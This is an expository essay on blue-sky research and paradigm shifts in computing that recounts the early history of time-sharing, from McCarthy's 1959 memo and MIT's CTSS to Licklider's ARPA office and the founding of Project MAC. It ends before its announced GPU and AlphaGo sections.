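# Blue-sky research and paradigm shifts in computing: time-sharing, GPUs and AlphaGo

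## What blue-sky research and a paradigm shift in computing mean

Blue-sky research is research that a funder pays for without requiring a product or an application. When researchers choose their questions out of their own interest, people also call it curiosity-driven research. Its defenders say that big practical advances often begin there, and several large changes in computing look like good evidence for this claim. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw images, turned out to suit scientific computing and then neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. All three came, at least in part, from research with no product in view. How well they support the claim depends on what "blue-sky" and "paradigm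 shift" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### What "blue-sky" runs together

Linden (2008), in *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK*, traces the phrase "blue skies research" to a 1976 article by the American physiologist Julius Comroe. Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's defence secretary and an opponent of basic research, had said that he did not care what makes the grass green. Comroe retorted that Wilson might as well have said he did not care what makes the sky blue. He then described how the British physicist John Tyndall made a sky-blue cloud in a glass tube in 1869 by shining a strong beam of light through fine particles. According to Comroe, Tyndall's work led to a test for bacteria-free air, helped convince scientists that Pasteur was right to reject spontaneous generation, and showed how the airways clean air on its way to the lungs.

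The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that governments use for counting research spending, defines basic research as work whose main aim is new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. The manual divides basic research into two kinds. Researchers do pure basic research to advance knowledge and make no effort to apply it, whereas oriented basic research is expected to help with some recognised problem, such as saving energy, even though nobody has a specific use in mind. Blue-sky research is close to pure basic research. Defining it by what the funder requires has a practical advantage over defining it by what the researcher had in mind, because the funder's terms are usually written down.

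Linden's own examples show the need for care. She traces three discoveries in cardiology back to their roots and presents them all as products of curiosity, but their origins differ. Medical ultrasound descends in good part from wartime work on detecting submarines, which had a clear practical purpose; only its use on the heart was unexpected. The heart-lung machine goes back to two physiologists, Verney and Eichholtz, who in the early 1920s used a pump to keep an isolated kidney supplied with blood so that they could study how it makes urine. Their work was not aimed at heart surgery. The discovery that adrenal extract raises blood pressure began with Oliver, a Harrogate doctor who experimented on his family in his spare time. He already suspected that such extracts might help patients with low blood pressure when he gave his son an injection.

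These stories involve three separate things: the researcher's motive, the funder's terms, and whether anyone foresaw the eventual use. Almost any combination of them is possible. For example, a navy can order a submarine detector, and decades later that work can lead to a heart scanner.

Issues in Science and Technology's *The False Dichotomy* argues for separating a funder's reasons for paying from the conditions under which researchers work. The US National Institutes of Health spend public money because the public wants cures, yet much of that money goes to basic biology under loose conditions. By contrast, the Mansfield Amendment of 1970 barred defence research money from any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The agencies responded by making academics explain the military value of their proposals, which most had no idea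 how to do. The Defense Department wanted much the same things from science as before, but it now asked each researcher to do more to justify their work in those terms.

Any claim that blue-sky research produced a breakthrough therefore has to survive three questions:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. What did the funder require?
3. Did anyone foresee the later use?

Asking who chose the problem is a substitute for asking about motive, because memos and proposals record who picked a question far more reliably than why they picked it. The answers also come in degrees. A funder may require a working weapon, a yearly report or nothing, and someone may foresee a use in outline but be wrong about its scale or customers. Predictions made before the event deserve more weight here than later recollections.

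### Directed and use-inspired research

In directed research, the funder names the wanted result in advance. A well-known official version in Britain is the "customer-contractor principle" of 1971, under which, according to Linden, Lord Rothschild's committee proposed that government control research funds more or less as a buyer would. Funders today tend to run both directed and undirected schemes, in very different proportions. *Science policies*, a survey of funding open to evolutionary biologists, classed about two-thirds of British programmes and around half of French ones as "top-down", meaning that they serve set goals. The European Research Council offered only blue-sky funding.

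Much excellent science is both driven by curiosity and useful, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between basic and applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) criticized that contrast, which he associated with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Bush's followers had pictured research as a line from basic to applied. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes replaced the line with two independent questions, which give four boxes.

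| | Considerations of use do not inspire the work | Considerations of use inspire the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The work seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **The work does not seek it** | No agreed name, though not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Pasteur does not fit on a single line from basic to applied research because he would belong at both ends. He sought to understand disease and fermentation at the deepest level by studying sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep, cholera in chickens and spoiled wine. Edison, by contrast, noticed an odd effect one night while heating a filament in a vacuum, wrote it in his notebook and went straight back to commercial lighting. Stokes repeats the economist Nathan Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering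 the electron if he had stopped to ask what the effect meant.

Understanding does not always come before technology, either. James Watt built his steam engine before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics, and *RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that thermodynamics owes a great deal to the engine. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces that nobody had seen until General Electric manufactured them. The research that led to the transistor cycled rapidly between basic and applied work, according to *Pasteur’s Quadrant*, a LessWrong essay that shares its title with Stokes's book.

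Stokes sorts research by what inspires it, while "blue-sky" and "directed" describe what the funder demands. A scientist with a practical problem in mind is therefore still doing blue-sky research if her funder asks for no application. This distinction matters a great deal in computing, where researchers often build what they study and can seldom claim to have had no thought of use. Even if a pioneer hoped to make something useful, the work may not have been directed.

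### Paradigms in science and in computing

The modern use of "paradigm" comes from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where it means, roughly, a scientific achievement that a whole field recognises and that supplies, for a time, model problems and solutions. Most scientists spend their working lives on what he called normal science, solving familiar kinds of puzzles by familiar methods. If enough results don't fit the paradigm, researchers lose confidence in it, a crisis follows, and a rival approach may win over the field. This change is a paradigm shift. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" inconsistently (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses), and in a 1969 postscript he reduced its meanings to two: the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, and the concrete solved problem on which its members model their own work. According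 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a solved problem suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and sets the standard for judging the answers.

Kuhn's account fits computing only loosely. He was explaining changes in the sciences, and he admitted in his preface that he had said almost nothing about the role of technological advance. Computing also uses the word "paradigm" differently. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (Kiasari, 2025) traces this usage to Robert Floyd's 1978 Turing Award lecture, which credited Kuhn but applied the word to things as small as the divide-and-conquer strategy behind a sorting method. Programmers today mix object-oriented, functional and procedural styles as the job requires, whereas Kuhn thought paradigms rarely coexisted peacefully in a mature science. Under a strict reading of his criteria, computing would still be waiting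 for its first paradigm. Michaelson (2020), in *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking*, instead treats the styles as overlapping traditions within one computer science.

Kiasari also criticizes Kuhn, who conceded that rival schools exist in science but called them rare and their contests short. Because Kuhn did not say how rare or how short, hardly any evidence could count against him. The poor fit may therefore be partly his fault.

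Machine learning comes closer. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, observe that researchers commit to a type of model, such as neural networks, and that this commitment guides which problems they take up and which solutions they try, much as a paradigm does. But a type of model is not a theory, and what spreads with it is largely material: data sets, chips, software packages, and tests on which it happens to do well.

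A workable definition for computing should keep the idea that a paradigm guides later work, without requiring a single dominant theory. A computing paradigm shift is a lasting change in how people build, use or program computers, after which most new work starts from the new approach. The old approach may survive, and the shift need not follow a crisis. A faster chip that runs the same programs in the same way does not qualify, and neither does a programming language that is popular for five years and then fades. The new approach also need not be better in every respect. Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of neural networks itself pushed the field towards judging models in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where neural networks do best.

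Under this definition, people can identify a shift only afterwards. The historian I. B. Cohen wanted a stricter test, which required the scientists involved to have seen themselves as revolutionaries at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that Copernicus fails this test, and that Max Planck, whose radiation formula of 1900 became a pillar of quantum theory, seems not to have thought of himself as a revolutionary for many years. Quite ordinary work can also open up a whole domain. Judging by consequences handles such cases well, but it makes a paradigm shift hard to commission in advance.

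### Planned and enabled breakthroughs

The biologist Max Perutz, whom Linden quotes, took the sceptical view that discoveries "cannot be planned", but added that well-run laboratories can foster them. Whether he was right is a question of fact only if "planned" and "fostered" are defined so that either term might not apply to a given discovery.

A breakthrough is planned if someone named its main result beforehand and a programme created to reach that result succeeded. For example, a ministry might want a machine that reads handwritten addresses with fewer than one error in a thousand, set up a laboratory to build it, and have the machine nine years later. The breakthrough would not count as planned if the laboratory had failed and the method had come from an outsider's work on bank cheques, or if the laboratory had missed its target and become famous for a way of compressing data. Nor would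 it count if the ministry had asked only for "progress in pattern recognition", because almost any outcome would have satisfied that request.

An enabled breakthrough is one that nobody specified but that funding, people, tools or freedom made more likely. Suppose a university pays a geometer for ten years to study how irregular shapes pack together, doesn't require the work to have a practical use, and gives her a computer that few of her rivals can match. A shipping firm later builds its loading software on her theorems. The breakthrough would not count as enabled if the firm had commissioned the theorems, because somebody would have specified the result. It would also not count if three other mathematicians with no such support had published the same theorems in the same year, because the university's support would have made little difference.

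The claim about likelihood is much harder to check, since nobody can rerun history without the grant. Historians can look at rivals who lacked the support, or at what happened when it stopped. The condition is needed despite this difficulty. Every researcher got some support, such as a salary, so without the condition every breakthrough would count as enabled. Parts of a single case can also get different labels. For example, engineers may build a machine exactly as requested, but its most important use may be one that nobody asked for.

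### The selection problem

Time-sharing, GPUs and AlphaGo were chosen because they succeeded, so even a complete account of them would not show how often similar research fails. Comroe's research shows how easily choosing only successes can mislead. According to Linden, Comroe asked American cardiologists which advances they valued most, traced those advances back, and found that more than 70% of the clinical tools came from curiosity-driven research with no cardiological aim. Congress then heard this as evidence that basic research was more likely to produce something clinically useful than research on a stated problem.

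That does not follow. Comroe measured the share of successes that came from undirected research, but a funder needs to know the share of undirected research that succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 out of 100 valued advances came from undirected projects and 30 from directed ones. If there were 10,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones, the undirected projects succeeded 0.7% of the time and the directed ones 3%, more than four times as often. If the two totals were swapped, the undirected projects would come out far ahead, even though they would still account for 70% of the advances.

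The missing totals are hard to recover because failures in undirected research attract little notice. A project with no stated goal cannot miss one, and curiosity-driven work that leads nowhere leaves only a few papers. Linden's other evidence is also skewed toward success. The three discoveries she discusses all succeeded, and the eight people she interviewed about scientific freedom were leading figures in their fields, including a Nobel laureate. She judges that the three discoveries would have been unlikely under goal-driven proposals with tight deadlines. That may well be true, but she does not compare them with research that had such deadlines.

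Better evidence must come from cases not chosen for their success. Programmes that announced a breakthrough in advance, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, left a public record of their promises, so their failures are as visible as their successes. Studies of research funding can go further by comparing large numbers of ordinary grants, including those with forgotten results.

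## Time-sharing: from McCarthy's memo to a working system at MIT

Time-sharing means switching one computer rapidly among many users, so that each seems to have it alone. Most large computers of the late 1950s used batch processing instead. Operators ran jobs one after another from a queue, and programmers had no contact with the machine while their jobs ran. Much of the push to change this came from John McCarthy, an MIT mathematician who wanted a better computer for his artificial intelligence research.

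### Batch processing in practice

MIT's Computation Center opened in 1957 with an IBM 704, a large scientific computer. The centre's director, the physicist Philip Morse, had obtained it through a bargain with IBM. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) reports that MIT used the machine for one eight-hour shift, about forty New England colleges had the second, and IBM kept the third. By 1958 the centre had more work than it could handle.

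A programmer punched a program onto cards and handed in the deck. On the machines that followed the 704, operators copied many decks onto a magnetic tape, the computer ran the jobs one at a time and wrote the results to a second tape, and a smaller computer printed them. *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959) reports that results at MIT took 3 to 36 hours. A programmer who found a mistake in the printout corrected a card and joined the queue again.

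Because each new run meant another long wait, programmers asked for a "dump", a printout of the contents of memory. McCarthy estimated that someone hunting an error might need only 20 of 1,000 printed numbers, but could not know in advance which 20, because they used each number to decide where to look next. Getting the numbers one per run would take at least 60 hours.

The method also wasted machine time. McCarthy supposed that a typical test of a 500-instruction program took three minutes, long enough for the 704 to execute each instruction 14,000 times. Finding the error by stepping through the program would take perhaps ten executions of each instruction. Most of the three minutes went to translating the program, converting numbers from one form to another, and reading and writing tapes and cards.

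Batch processing made economic sense, because a very expensive machine stood idle while a programmer sat alone at the controls and thought. Not everyone objected to the delays, either. At a planning meeting in March 1959, whose minutes survive with the MIT Computation Center's *On Operator Systems* (1959), one experienced user said her group could get by on two runs a day for the present. Dean Arden, the centre's director of research, said that a user connected directly to the machine would waste a lot of computer time.

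### A typewriter, a wind tunnel and a memo

McCarthy arrived at MIT from Dartmouth College in September 1957. He already thought a computer with many terminals was the right way to compute, and was surprised to find that no manufacturer was working towards one. His immediate motive was artificial intelligence research. In *Notes on the History of Time-Sharing at M.I.T*, McCarthy (1972) recalled believing that this research needed interaction with the machine, above all for his proposed Advice Taker, a program meant to reason from facts that people gave it.

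McCarthy first needed an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend one program, run another, and later resume the first where it stopped. With Marvin Minsky, a fellow pioneer of artificial intelligence, he worked out a cheap way to add one to the 704. Pressing a typewriter key would put the machine into an existing "trapping mode", and at its next jump instruction the processor would go to a fixed place in memory. A short program there would collect the character and return to the interrupted job. Once a message was complete, the program would copy the contents of memory onto a magnetic drum, a rotating storage device, and load another program to process the message. McCarthy chose this scheme partly because he was shy about asking for larger changes, as he didn't understand electronics well enough to read the logic diagrams.

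IBM gave permission, but the centre's staff put other work first. Then McCarthy heard that IBM had already built something better. It had developed a "real time package" for the aircraft maker Boeing that let a 704 take in readings from a wind tunnel. The package could interrupt the processor after any instruction, without waiting for a jump, and had its own register for exchanging data with outside devices. It rented for about $2,500 a month. MIT asked for it free, and after many months IBM agreed, giving MIT its first interrupt hardware for interactive computing.

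McCarthy sent Morse a memo on 1 January 1959, before the typewriter experiments. He assumed that IBM would give MIT a new transistorized machine in about July 1960, and proposed to run it by time-sharing from the start. He wanted to cut the response time for some purposes from hours to about one second, and thought that people would get their programs working five times faster. A quick response was affordable only if the computer served other customers while one was thinking. He called this "the way all computers will be operated in the future".

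The memo also listed unsolved problems. Engineers had already developed most of the necessary equipment, but for systems whose programs were finished and written to run together. A time-shared machine would hold a changing set of programs written by unrelated people, most of them faulty. McCarthy needed ways to allocate memory automatically, to recover when a program stopped or looped forever, and to keep a bad program from destroying others. He suggested hardware to protect programs from each other but thought software techniques would be enough, and he complained of "an excessive tendency to worry" about the problem.

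Some people later suspected that McCarthy had misdated the memo by a year, a common mistake in January. He noted that it referred to a "transistorized 709", whereas by the end of 1959 everyone called that machine the 7090. The Computation Center's papers of February and March 1959 support him, since they discuss time-sharing on a 7090 by name.

After the typewriter was finally working, McCarthy demonstrated it to MIT's industrial sponsors. *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (McCarthy, 1983) describes how the audience watched from a fourth-floor lecture room, over a rented closed-circuit television link, while he sat at the computer downstairs and typed commands in LISP, the programming language he had designed for artificial intelligence. In this technique, which the staff called "time-stealing", a small program at the bottom of memory collected his characters while an ordinary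 batch job ran, but the computer did not respond to them until that job had finished. The demonstration succeeded because the centre limited jobs to one minute at certain hours. Real time-sharing would have to interrupt jobs before they finished.

### How time-sharing works

Fernando Corbató, a physicist by training who had become the centre's associate director, began the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in spring 1961 with two of the centre's programmers, Marjorie Daggett (then Marjorie Merwin) and Robert Daley. A controlling program called the supervisor stayed in memory permanently, and users typed commands to it. It ran one user's program for a short burst, stopped it, ran the next person's, and so on. If the turns came round quickly enough, everyone got an answer before becoming impatient.

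The supervisor used a clock to interrupt programs that didn't stop on their own. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System*, a programmer's guide by Corbato, Daggett and colleagues (1963), describes a clock that advanced every sixtieth of a second. The supervisor set it to interrupt the running program about every 200 milliseconds, an interval called the quantum, which was the basic unit of computing time. At each interrupt, the supervisor took in what people had typed and checked whether it was someone else's turn, so a program caught in an endless loop lost its turn like any other.

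Memory protection solved the problem that McCarthy had hoped to manage with software. Two registers in the modified IBM machine marked the lowest and highest 256-word blocks of memory that the current program could use. The processor compared every address with these limits, and any reference outside them returned control to the supervisor. Instructions that operated tapes, disks or typewriters also returned control to the supervisor, so a user's program had to ask it to do the reading and writing. The program made the request by deliberately attempting a forbidden jump, which the supervisor recognised as a call for service.

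A third register handled relocation. The hardware added its contents to every address as the program ran, so the supervisor could put a program back in a different part of memory without rewriting it. CTSS did without this feature for some time because the supervisor always loaded users' programs at the same starting address.

Memory seldom had room for everyone's program at once, so the supervisor had to swap them, copying one program out, along with the state of the processor, and bringing another in. The first version of CTSS swapped to magnetic tape, and later versions swapped to disk and then to drum. Swapping to disk took about an eighth of a second for every thousand words of program. Eight people with thousand-word programs could therefore all get a trivial answer within a second, but a program filling the 32,000-word memory took about four seconds to move.

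Corbató's scheduler, the part of the supervisor that picks the next program, took account of this difference. Simple rotation works badly because the machine can spend most of its time moving large programs in and out for tiny bursts of work. The scheduler used several queues instead, numbered from 0 upwards, and always served the lowest-numbered queue that had anyone in it. A program in queue ℓ ran for 2^ℓ quanta. Its starting queue depended on its size:

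ℓ = ⌊log₂(⌊S/W⌋ + 1)⌋

Here S is the program's size in words, W is the number of words the machine can swap in and out during one quantum, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a quantum of 0.2 seconds and the disk speed just given, W is 1,600. A 1,000-word program starts in queue 0 and gets 0.2 seconds at a time. A 5,000-word program starts in queue 2 and gets 0.8 seconds, a little more than the 0.6 seconds it takes to swap.

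If a program used up its burst without finishing, the scheduler moved it to the next queue, where it waited behind everything in the earlier queues but ran for twice as long when its turn came. Short requests got quick answers, while long calculations ran in longer and longer bursts and so lost a smaller share of their time to swapping. Users did not have to declare how long their programs would take, because the scheduler moved long jobs to later queues as they ran. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) calculated that the processor would always spend at least half its time computing, since each burst lasted at least as long as the swap. The bound is only approximate, because rounding gives some programs a burst shorter than their swap and some programs finish before their burst is up.

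The scheduler in the working system had nine queues and a basic burst of half a second. Small programs started in queue 2, with a two-second burst, and larger ones in queue 3, with a four-second burst. A program that had waited more than a minute moved up a queue, so a stream of short requests could not shut it out indefinitely.

### How many people one processor can serve

CTSS also supplied the first good measurements of how people behave at a terminal. For his MIT doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, Scherr (1965) recorded about 80,000 commands over 112 working hours in the winter of 1964–65. By then CTSS ran on an IBM 7094, a faster successor to the 7090, and swapped mostly to a drum. On average, a user spent 35.2 seconds thinking, typing and reading between requests, and each request took 0.88 seconds of computing and 0.56 seconds of swapping. The processor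 did nothing else during a swap, so each request occupied it for 1.44 seconds.

One user's full cycle therefore lasts at least 36.64 seconds, and the machine is busy for 1.44 of them. If requests arrived in perfect rotation, one processor could serve 36.64 ÷ 1.44, or about 25 people, without any user waiting for another. If swapping took no time, it could serve 36.08 ÷ 0.88, or 41.

People don't arrive in perfect rotation, of course. Several press the return key together and then the machine has nothing to do for a few seconds. Scherr handled this with a simple probability model, which gives the average response time as

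R = nP ÷ (1 − p₀) − T

where n is the number of users, P the processor time per request, T the thinking time, and p₀ the chance that nobody is waiting. With 25 users the processor is idle about 13.2% of the time, and R comes to 25 × 1.44 ÷ 0.868 − 35.2, or about 6.3 seconds. With 40 users it is almost never idle, so R is close to 40 × 1.44 − 35.2. The table applies the formula to three sizes of crowd.

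| Users | Average response, swapping included | Average response if swapping were free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 25 | 6.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 40 | 22.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

Swapping adds only about half a second to each request, but with 25 users it more than triples the wait, because everyone in the queue waits for everyone else's swaps. Scherr's more detailed simulation of CTSS gave 7.0 seconds for 25 users, close to the simple formula. About 28 people used the real system at once on an average weekday, so it was running near its limit.

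In Scherr's simulation of plain rotation with 25 users, cutting bursts from two seconds to half a second raised the average response time from 7.3 seconds to 10.7, because the machine swapped much more often. Ten-second bursts gave 8.1 seconds, because short requests got stuck behind long ones. CTSS's queues did only slightly better on average than the best of these, and mainly sped up short requests while slowing long ones.

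### The demonstration of November 1961

CTSS began as a stopgap. Because McCarthy's main interest was artificial intelligence, Morse had asked him to hand the time-sharing project to Herbert Teager, a new assistant professor of electrical engineering. Teager persuaded IBM to build memory protection and relocation into MIT's next machine, and these features did not cause the severe slowdown McCarthy had expected. But several colleagues found Teager's plans for the whole system grandiose or vague, and Corbató thought a modest demonstration on the existing IBM 709 would show people what interactive computing was for.

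Corbató's group used typewriters that Teager's group had connected to the computer. The supervisor took up 5,000 words of memory, and the remaining 27,000 held one user's program at a time. Each user had one magnetic tape for files and another for their program when it was swapped out. By November 1961 the system worked well enough to show to visitors.

Accounts differ on how many people the system served. According to Corbató, Daggett and Daley's paper, three people sat at typewriters and the fourth "user" was the ordinary batch queue, which ran whenever the others left the processor free. The IEEE Computer Society's biographical profile *Fernando Jose Corbató* gives four typewriters, whereas Daley remembered a three-user system. The batch queue was important to the system's chances at MIT because it let the centre offer time-sharing without asking hundreds of existing users to give up their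 programs and languages. This also explains the word "compatible" in the system's name.

Corbató later said that the aim had been to convince people, many of whom "did not understand what it meant to interact". According to the 1962 paper, once users were accustomed to the computer's response, a delay of even a fraction of a minute seemed exasperatingly long. Regular service at MIT did not begin until the summer of 1963, by which time ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was paying for a much larger effort.

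Other groups nearby were building similar systems on a much smaller computer, the PDP-1 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Around 1960 McCarthy began advising Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and explained time-sharing to two of its staff, J. C. R. Licklider and Edward Fredkin. Fredkin surprised him by proposing to build a time-sharing system on the PDP-1, and persuaded DEC's chief engineer to build an interrupt system and a drum suited to fast swapping. When Fredkin left, McCarthy took over, consulting one day a week. McCarthy recalled that the system was finished in the summer of 1962. At MIT, Jack Dennis and his students wrote another time-sharing system for a PDP-1 that DEC had given to the electrical engineering department. DECUS (1963), the proceedings of DEC's user society, records demonstrations of both systems.

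BBN barely used its system because the firm had few computer users, and they were content to keep booking the whole machine in turn. It also installed a larger PDP-1 system at Massachusetts General Hospital. That system failed, and McCarthy thought the main reason was that it came too early. Both systems were based on sound ideas, so time-sharing evidently succeeded at MIT partly because the centre had many impatient programmers.

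### Who thought of it first

The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey gave a paper called "Time Sharing in Large Fast Computers" at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and for years people credited him with the idea. But Strachey mostly meant what engineers now call multiprogramming, in which a computer stays busy by working on one program while another waits for a slow tape or printer. McCarthy used the term for a system that saves people's time by giving each of many users at terminals the impression of having their own machine.

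Corbató and his co-authors drew this distinction in 1962 and listed Strachey's paper among the references for the second meaning. In 1966 Corbató and Robert Fano, another MIT professor, credited Strachey with time-sharing in *Scientific American*. McCarthy complained, and Corbató was surprised to find the 1959 memo in the files. The magazine's correction said that McCarthy and Strachey had developed the idea independently. McCarthy thought this was also wrong, because he believed Strachey had not had the idea at all. *Principles of Time Sharing*, an IBM text (Cluff, 1969), nevertheless repeated the story that the two men had invented it at nearly the same time.

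In a 1974 letter to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, Strachey wrote that his paper was mainly about multiprogramming. The paper allowed for one programmer testing a program at a console while other jobs ran, but he had not envisaged a system like CTSS. He still considered his use of the term "time-sharing" the more natural one.

McCarthy has the stronger claim to time-sharing as people came to know it, but he was partly to blame for the confusion. He published little and argued mostly in conversation. After reading Strachey's paper carelessly, he cited it in a lecture at MIT as though it described his own idea. In his memo he called the ideas "not especially new", a phrase he later struggled to explain.

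### The capacity McCarthy missed and the survey he refused

McCarthy called underestimating the computing power needed the major technical error in his 1959 ideas. He calculated in the memo that if a programmer could find an error with 1/1,400 of the instructions executed in a three-minute run, the search would take about an eighth of a second on the 704. Scherr found that a single request to run or debug a program used 1.5 seconds on average on a much faster machine, not counting the swap. McCarthy had counted the instructions in the user's own program but little of the work around it, such as loading and finding files. In 1983 he wrote that he still did not understand where all the time went in time-sharing installations, "and neither does anyone else".

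He was right about demand, at least at MIT. While CTSS was taking shape, MIT was also planning its next generation of computers, and McCarthy chaired the technical committee, which wanted to build everything around time-sharing. The plan stalled because the committee's first cost estimates were very large, IBM asked MIT to wait for its own offer, and a patent dispute over magnetic core memory soured relations between the two. MIT's president, Julius Stratton, then proposed a fuller market survey to find out how much the university's computer users wanted time-sharing. McCarthy compared this to surveying ditch diggers to establish the need for steam shovels, and didn't want to do it. Stanford invited him at about this time, and he left MIT in the autumn of 1962.

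The minutes of March 1959 suggest that a survey would have misled MIT, since users who had planned their work around two runs a day could say they were managing. At BBN, however, users preferred to book the whole machine, and a survey might have saved the firm some trouble.

### Who chose, who paid and what they foresaw

The researchers chose the problem themselves. No funder asked McCarthy for time-sharing; he wanted it as a tool for other research. Corbató wanted it because his computing centre could not keep up with its users.

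The funding had a stated subject but apparently came with few obligations. MIT received a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for time-sharing, and Corbató used part of it. His group's 1963 guide also thanks the Office of Naval Research and the Ford Foundation for partial support. By McCarthy's estimate, IBM contributed more than a million dollars' worth of equipment. It expected something in return, but not a time-sharing product. In the early 1960s it still had its shift on the MIT machine, and when its president went yacht racing, operators had to stop whatever was running to compute the handicaps. Corbató recalled that CTSS "started out not as a planned project", and thought his group had been able to build it piece by piece because they had no promises to deliver on.

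The funders' terms therefore made this blue-sky research, although both researchers had a use in mind from the beginning. The NSF's part is the hardest to judge, because the proposal named time-sharing and might have contained promises that nobody remembered later. Even so, MIT's own researchers had put time-sharing in the proposal.

McCarthy predicted that time-sharing would become the normal way to run computers, and expected quick debugging to be its first benefit. The 1962 paper added teaching programs and businesses that would rent a terminal instead of buying a computer. The 1963 guide listed airline reservations, library searches and text editing.

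The early designers of time-sharing largely missed the importance of files. McCarthy had wanted programs kept on magnetic disks, but his reasons were to save machine time and avoid the errors people made when combining card decks by hand. Tom Van Vleck, who later helped to run CTSS, recalled that its designers had expected interactive computing and remote debugging to matter most. Keeping everyone's files on one machine turned out to matter more. People began to write tools that worked on each other's files, to share data through common directories, and then to send each other mail.

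## Time-sharing: Licklider's ARPA office and Project MAC

ARPA came to time-sharing through a military problem. In June 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted better "command and control", the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and issue orders, and the Pentagon assigned ARPA to develop them. ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, for advice. In November 1961 the institute recommended research on programming methods, languages for communication between people and machines, more dependable computers, and basic questions such as how people recognise patterns and solve problems. Its report did not mention time-sharing, but of the first nine organisations that ARPA's new computing office funded in 1963, eight had work related to it.

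### How command and control became interactive computing

The main reason was J. C. R. Licklider, the BBN psychologist whose group had built a time-sharing system with McCarthy's help. In October 1962 he became the first director of the new Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he recalled that ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, had approached him and a colleague, Fred Frick. Neither wanted to leave his work, but Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon official, convinced them that one of them had to, and they tossed a coin.

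Licklider told Fubini and Ruina that command and control was essentially a problem of interaction between people and computers. He argued that batch processing was useless for it, since nobody can direct a battle while writing a program and waiting for the printout. Both men agreed. Officials at first thought he was running a command and control office, so he took every chance to tell them that his mission was interactive computing, until they thought so too.

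Van Vleck (2025), in *Project MAC*, quotes a different story that Corbató had heard: the Cuban missile crisis showed that the Pentagon's information systems were nearly unusable, so it recruited Licklider. The dates don't fit, because ARPA had held the assignment for sixteen months when the crisis broke out in October 1962, and Licklider took up his post that same month. The crisis may well have made the Pentagon more willing to keep funding the work.

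Licklider remembered a first budget of about $14 million. Of that, $7 million to $9 million was already going to the System Development Corporation (SDC), a software company in Santa Monica that did command and control research. Ruina had much bigger missile programmes to worry about, and wanted only an occasional report on whether the work was on track. Licklider called this "benign neglect".

### Symbiosis and the thinking center

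Licklider set out his programme in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", published in March 1960, before he had any government money to spend. The paper drew partly on records he had kept of his own working day. He found that he spent almost all of his supposed thinking time getting into a position to think. Once, he and a former student saw the pattern in a large set of experimental results only after they had spread about a hundred sheets of graph paper over a floor and looked down on them from a mezzanine. He wanted the computer to do the routine preparation and leave people the work that needed judgement.

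This put him at odds with military planners who hoped to automate the whole process. In 1958 he had told the Air Force, which paid for much of his research, that machines would need 10 to 20 years before they could do much militarily significant thinking alone. In the 1960 paper he wrote that it might take 500. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected that for a fairly long time before then, the main advances would come from people and computers working closely together.

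The first obstacle Licklider listed was the mismatch in speed between people and large computers, and he proposed time-sharing as the solution. He pictured that in 10 or 15 years there would be a "thinking center" that would do the work of a library and also help its users reason. Fast communication lines would link such centres into a network, and the users would split the cost of huge memories and elaborate programs.

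Licklider had sketched much of this in "The Truly SAGE System", an unpublished manuscript dated 20 August 1957. The title plays on SAGE, the air-defence network in which computers combined radar reports and operators worked at display screens. Licklider had advised the laboratory that developed SAGE, and he proposed something similar for scientists and engineers, with each computer "operated on a time-sharing basis by a number of people". He wrote this sixteen months before McCarthy's memo, and McCarthy could not later remember whether the two had talked about it by then. The manuscript complicates McCarthy's claim to the idea, though Licklider was describing what a centre should offer its users, while McCarthy had a scheme for modifying a particular machine.

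### The founding of Project MAC

By the autumn of 1962, MIT's plan for a large time-sharing computer had been stalled for more than a year. According to Corbató's 2014 slides *Early Days*, Licklider came to sound out the faculty with about $10 million to spend. Corbató called the meeting a "disaster of bickering".

In November Licklider and Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, attended a military conference at Hot Springs, Virginia, and took the same train back to Washington. Fano was known for his work in information theory and had learned programming only around 1960, in a course that Corbató and McCarthy taught. On the train Licklider suggested that MIT bring its scattered computer researchers together in one large project. He offered $2 million for 1963 and $3 million for 1964, if Fano could work out how to spend it.

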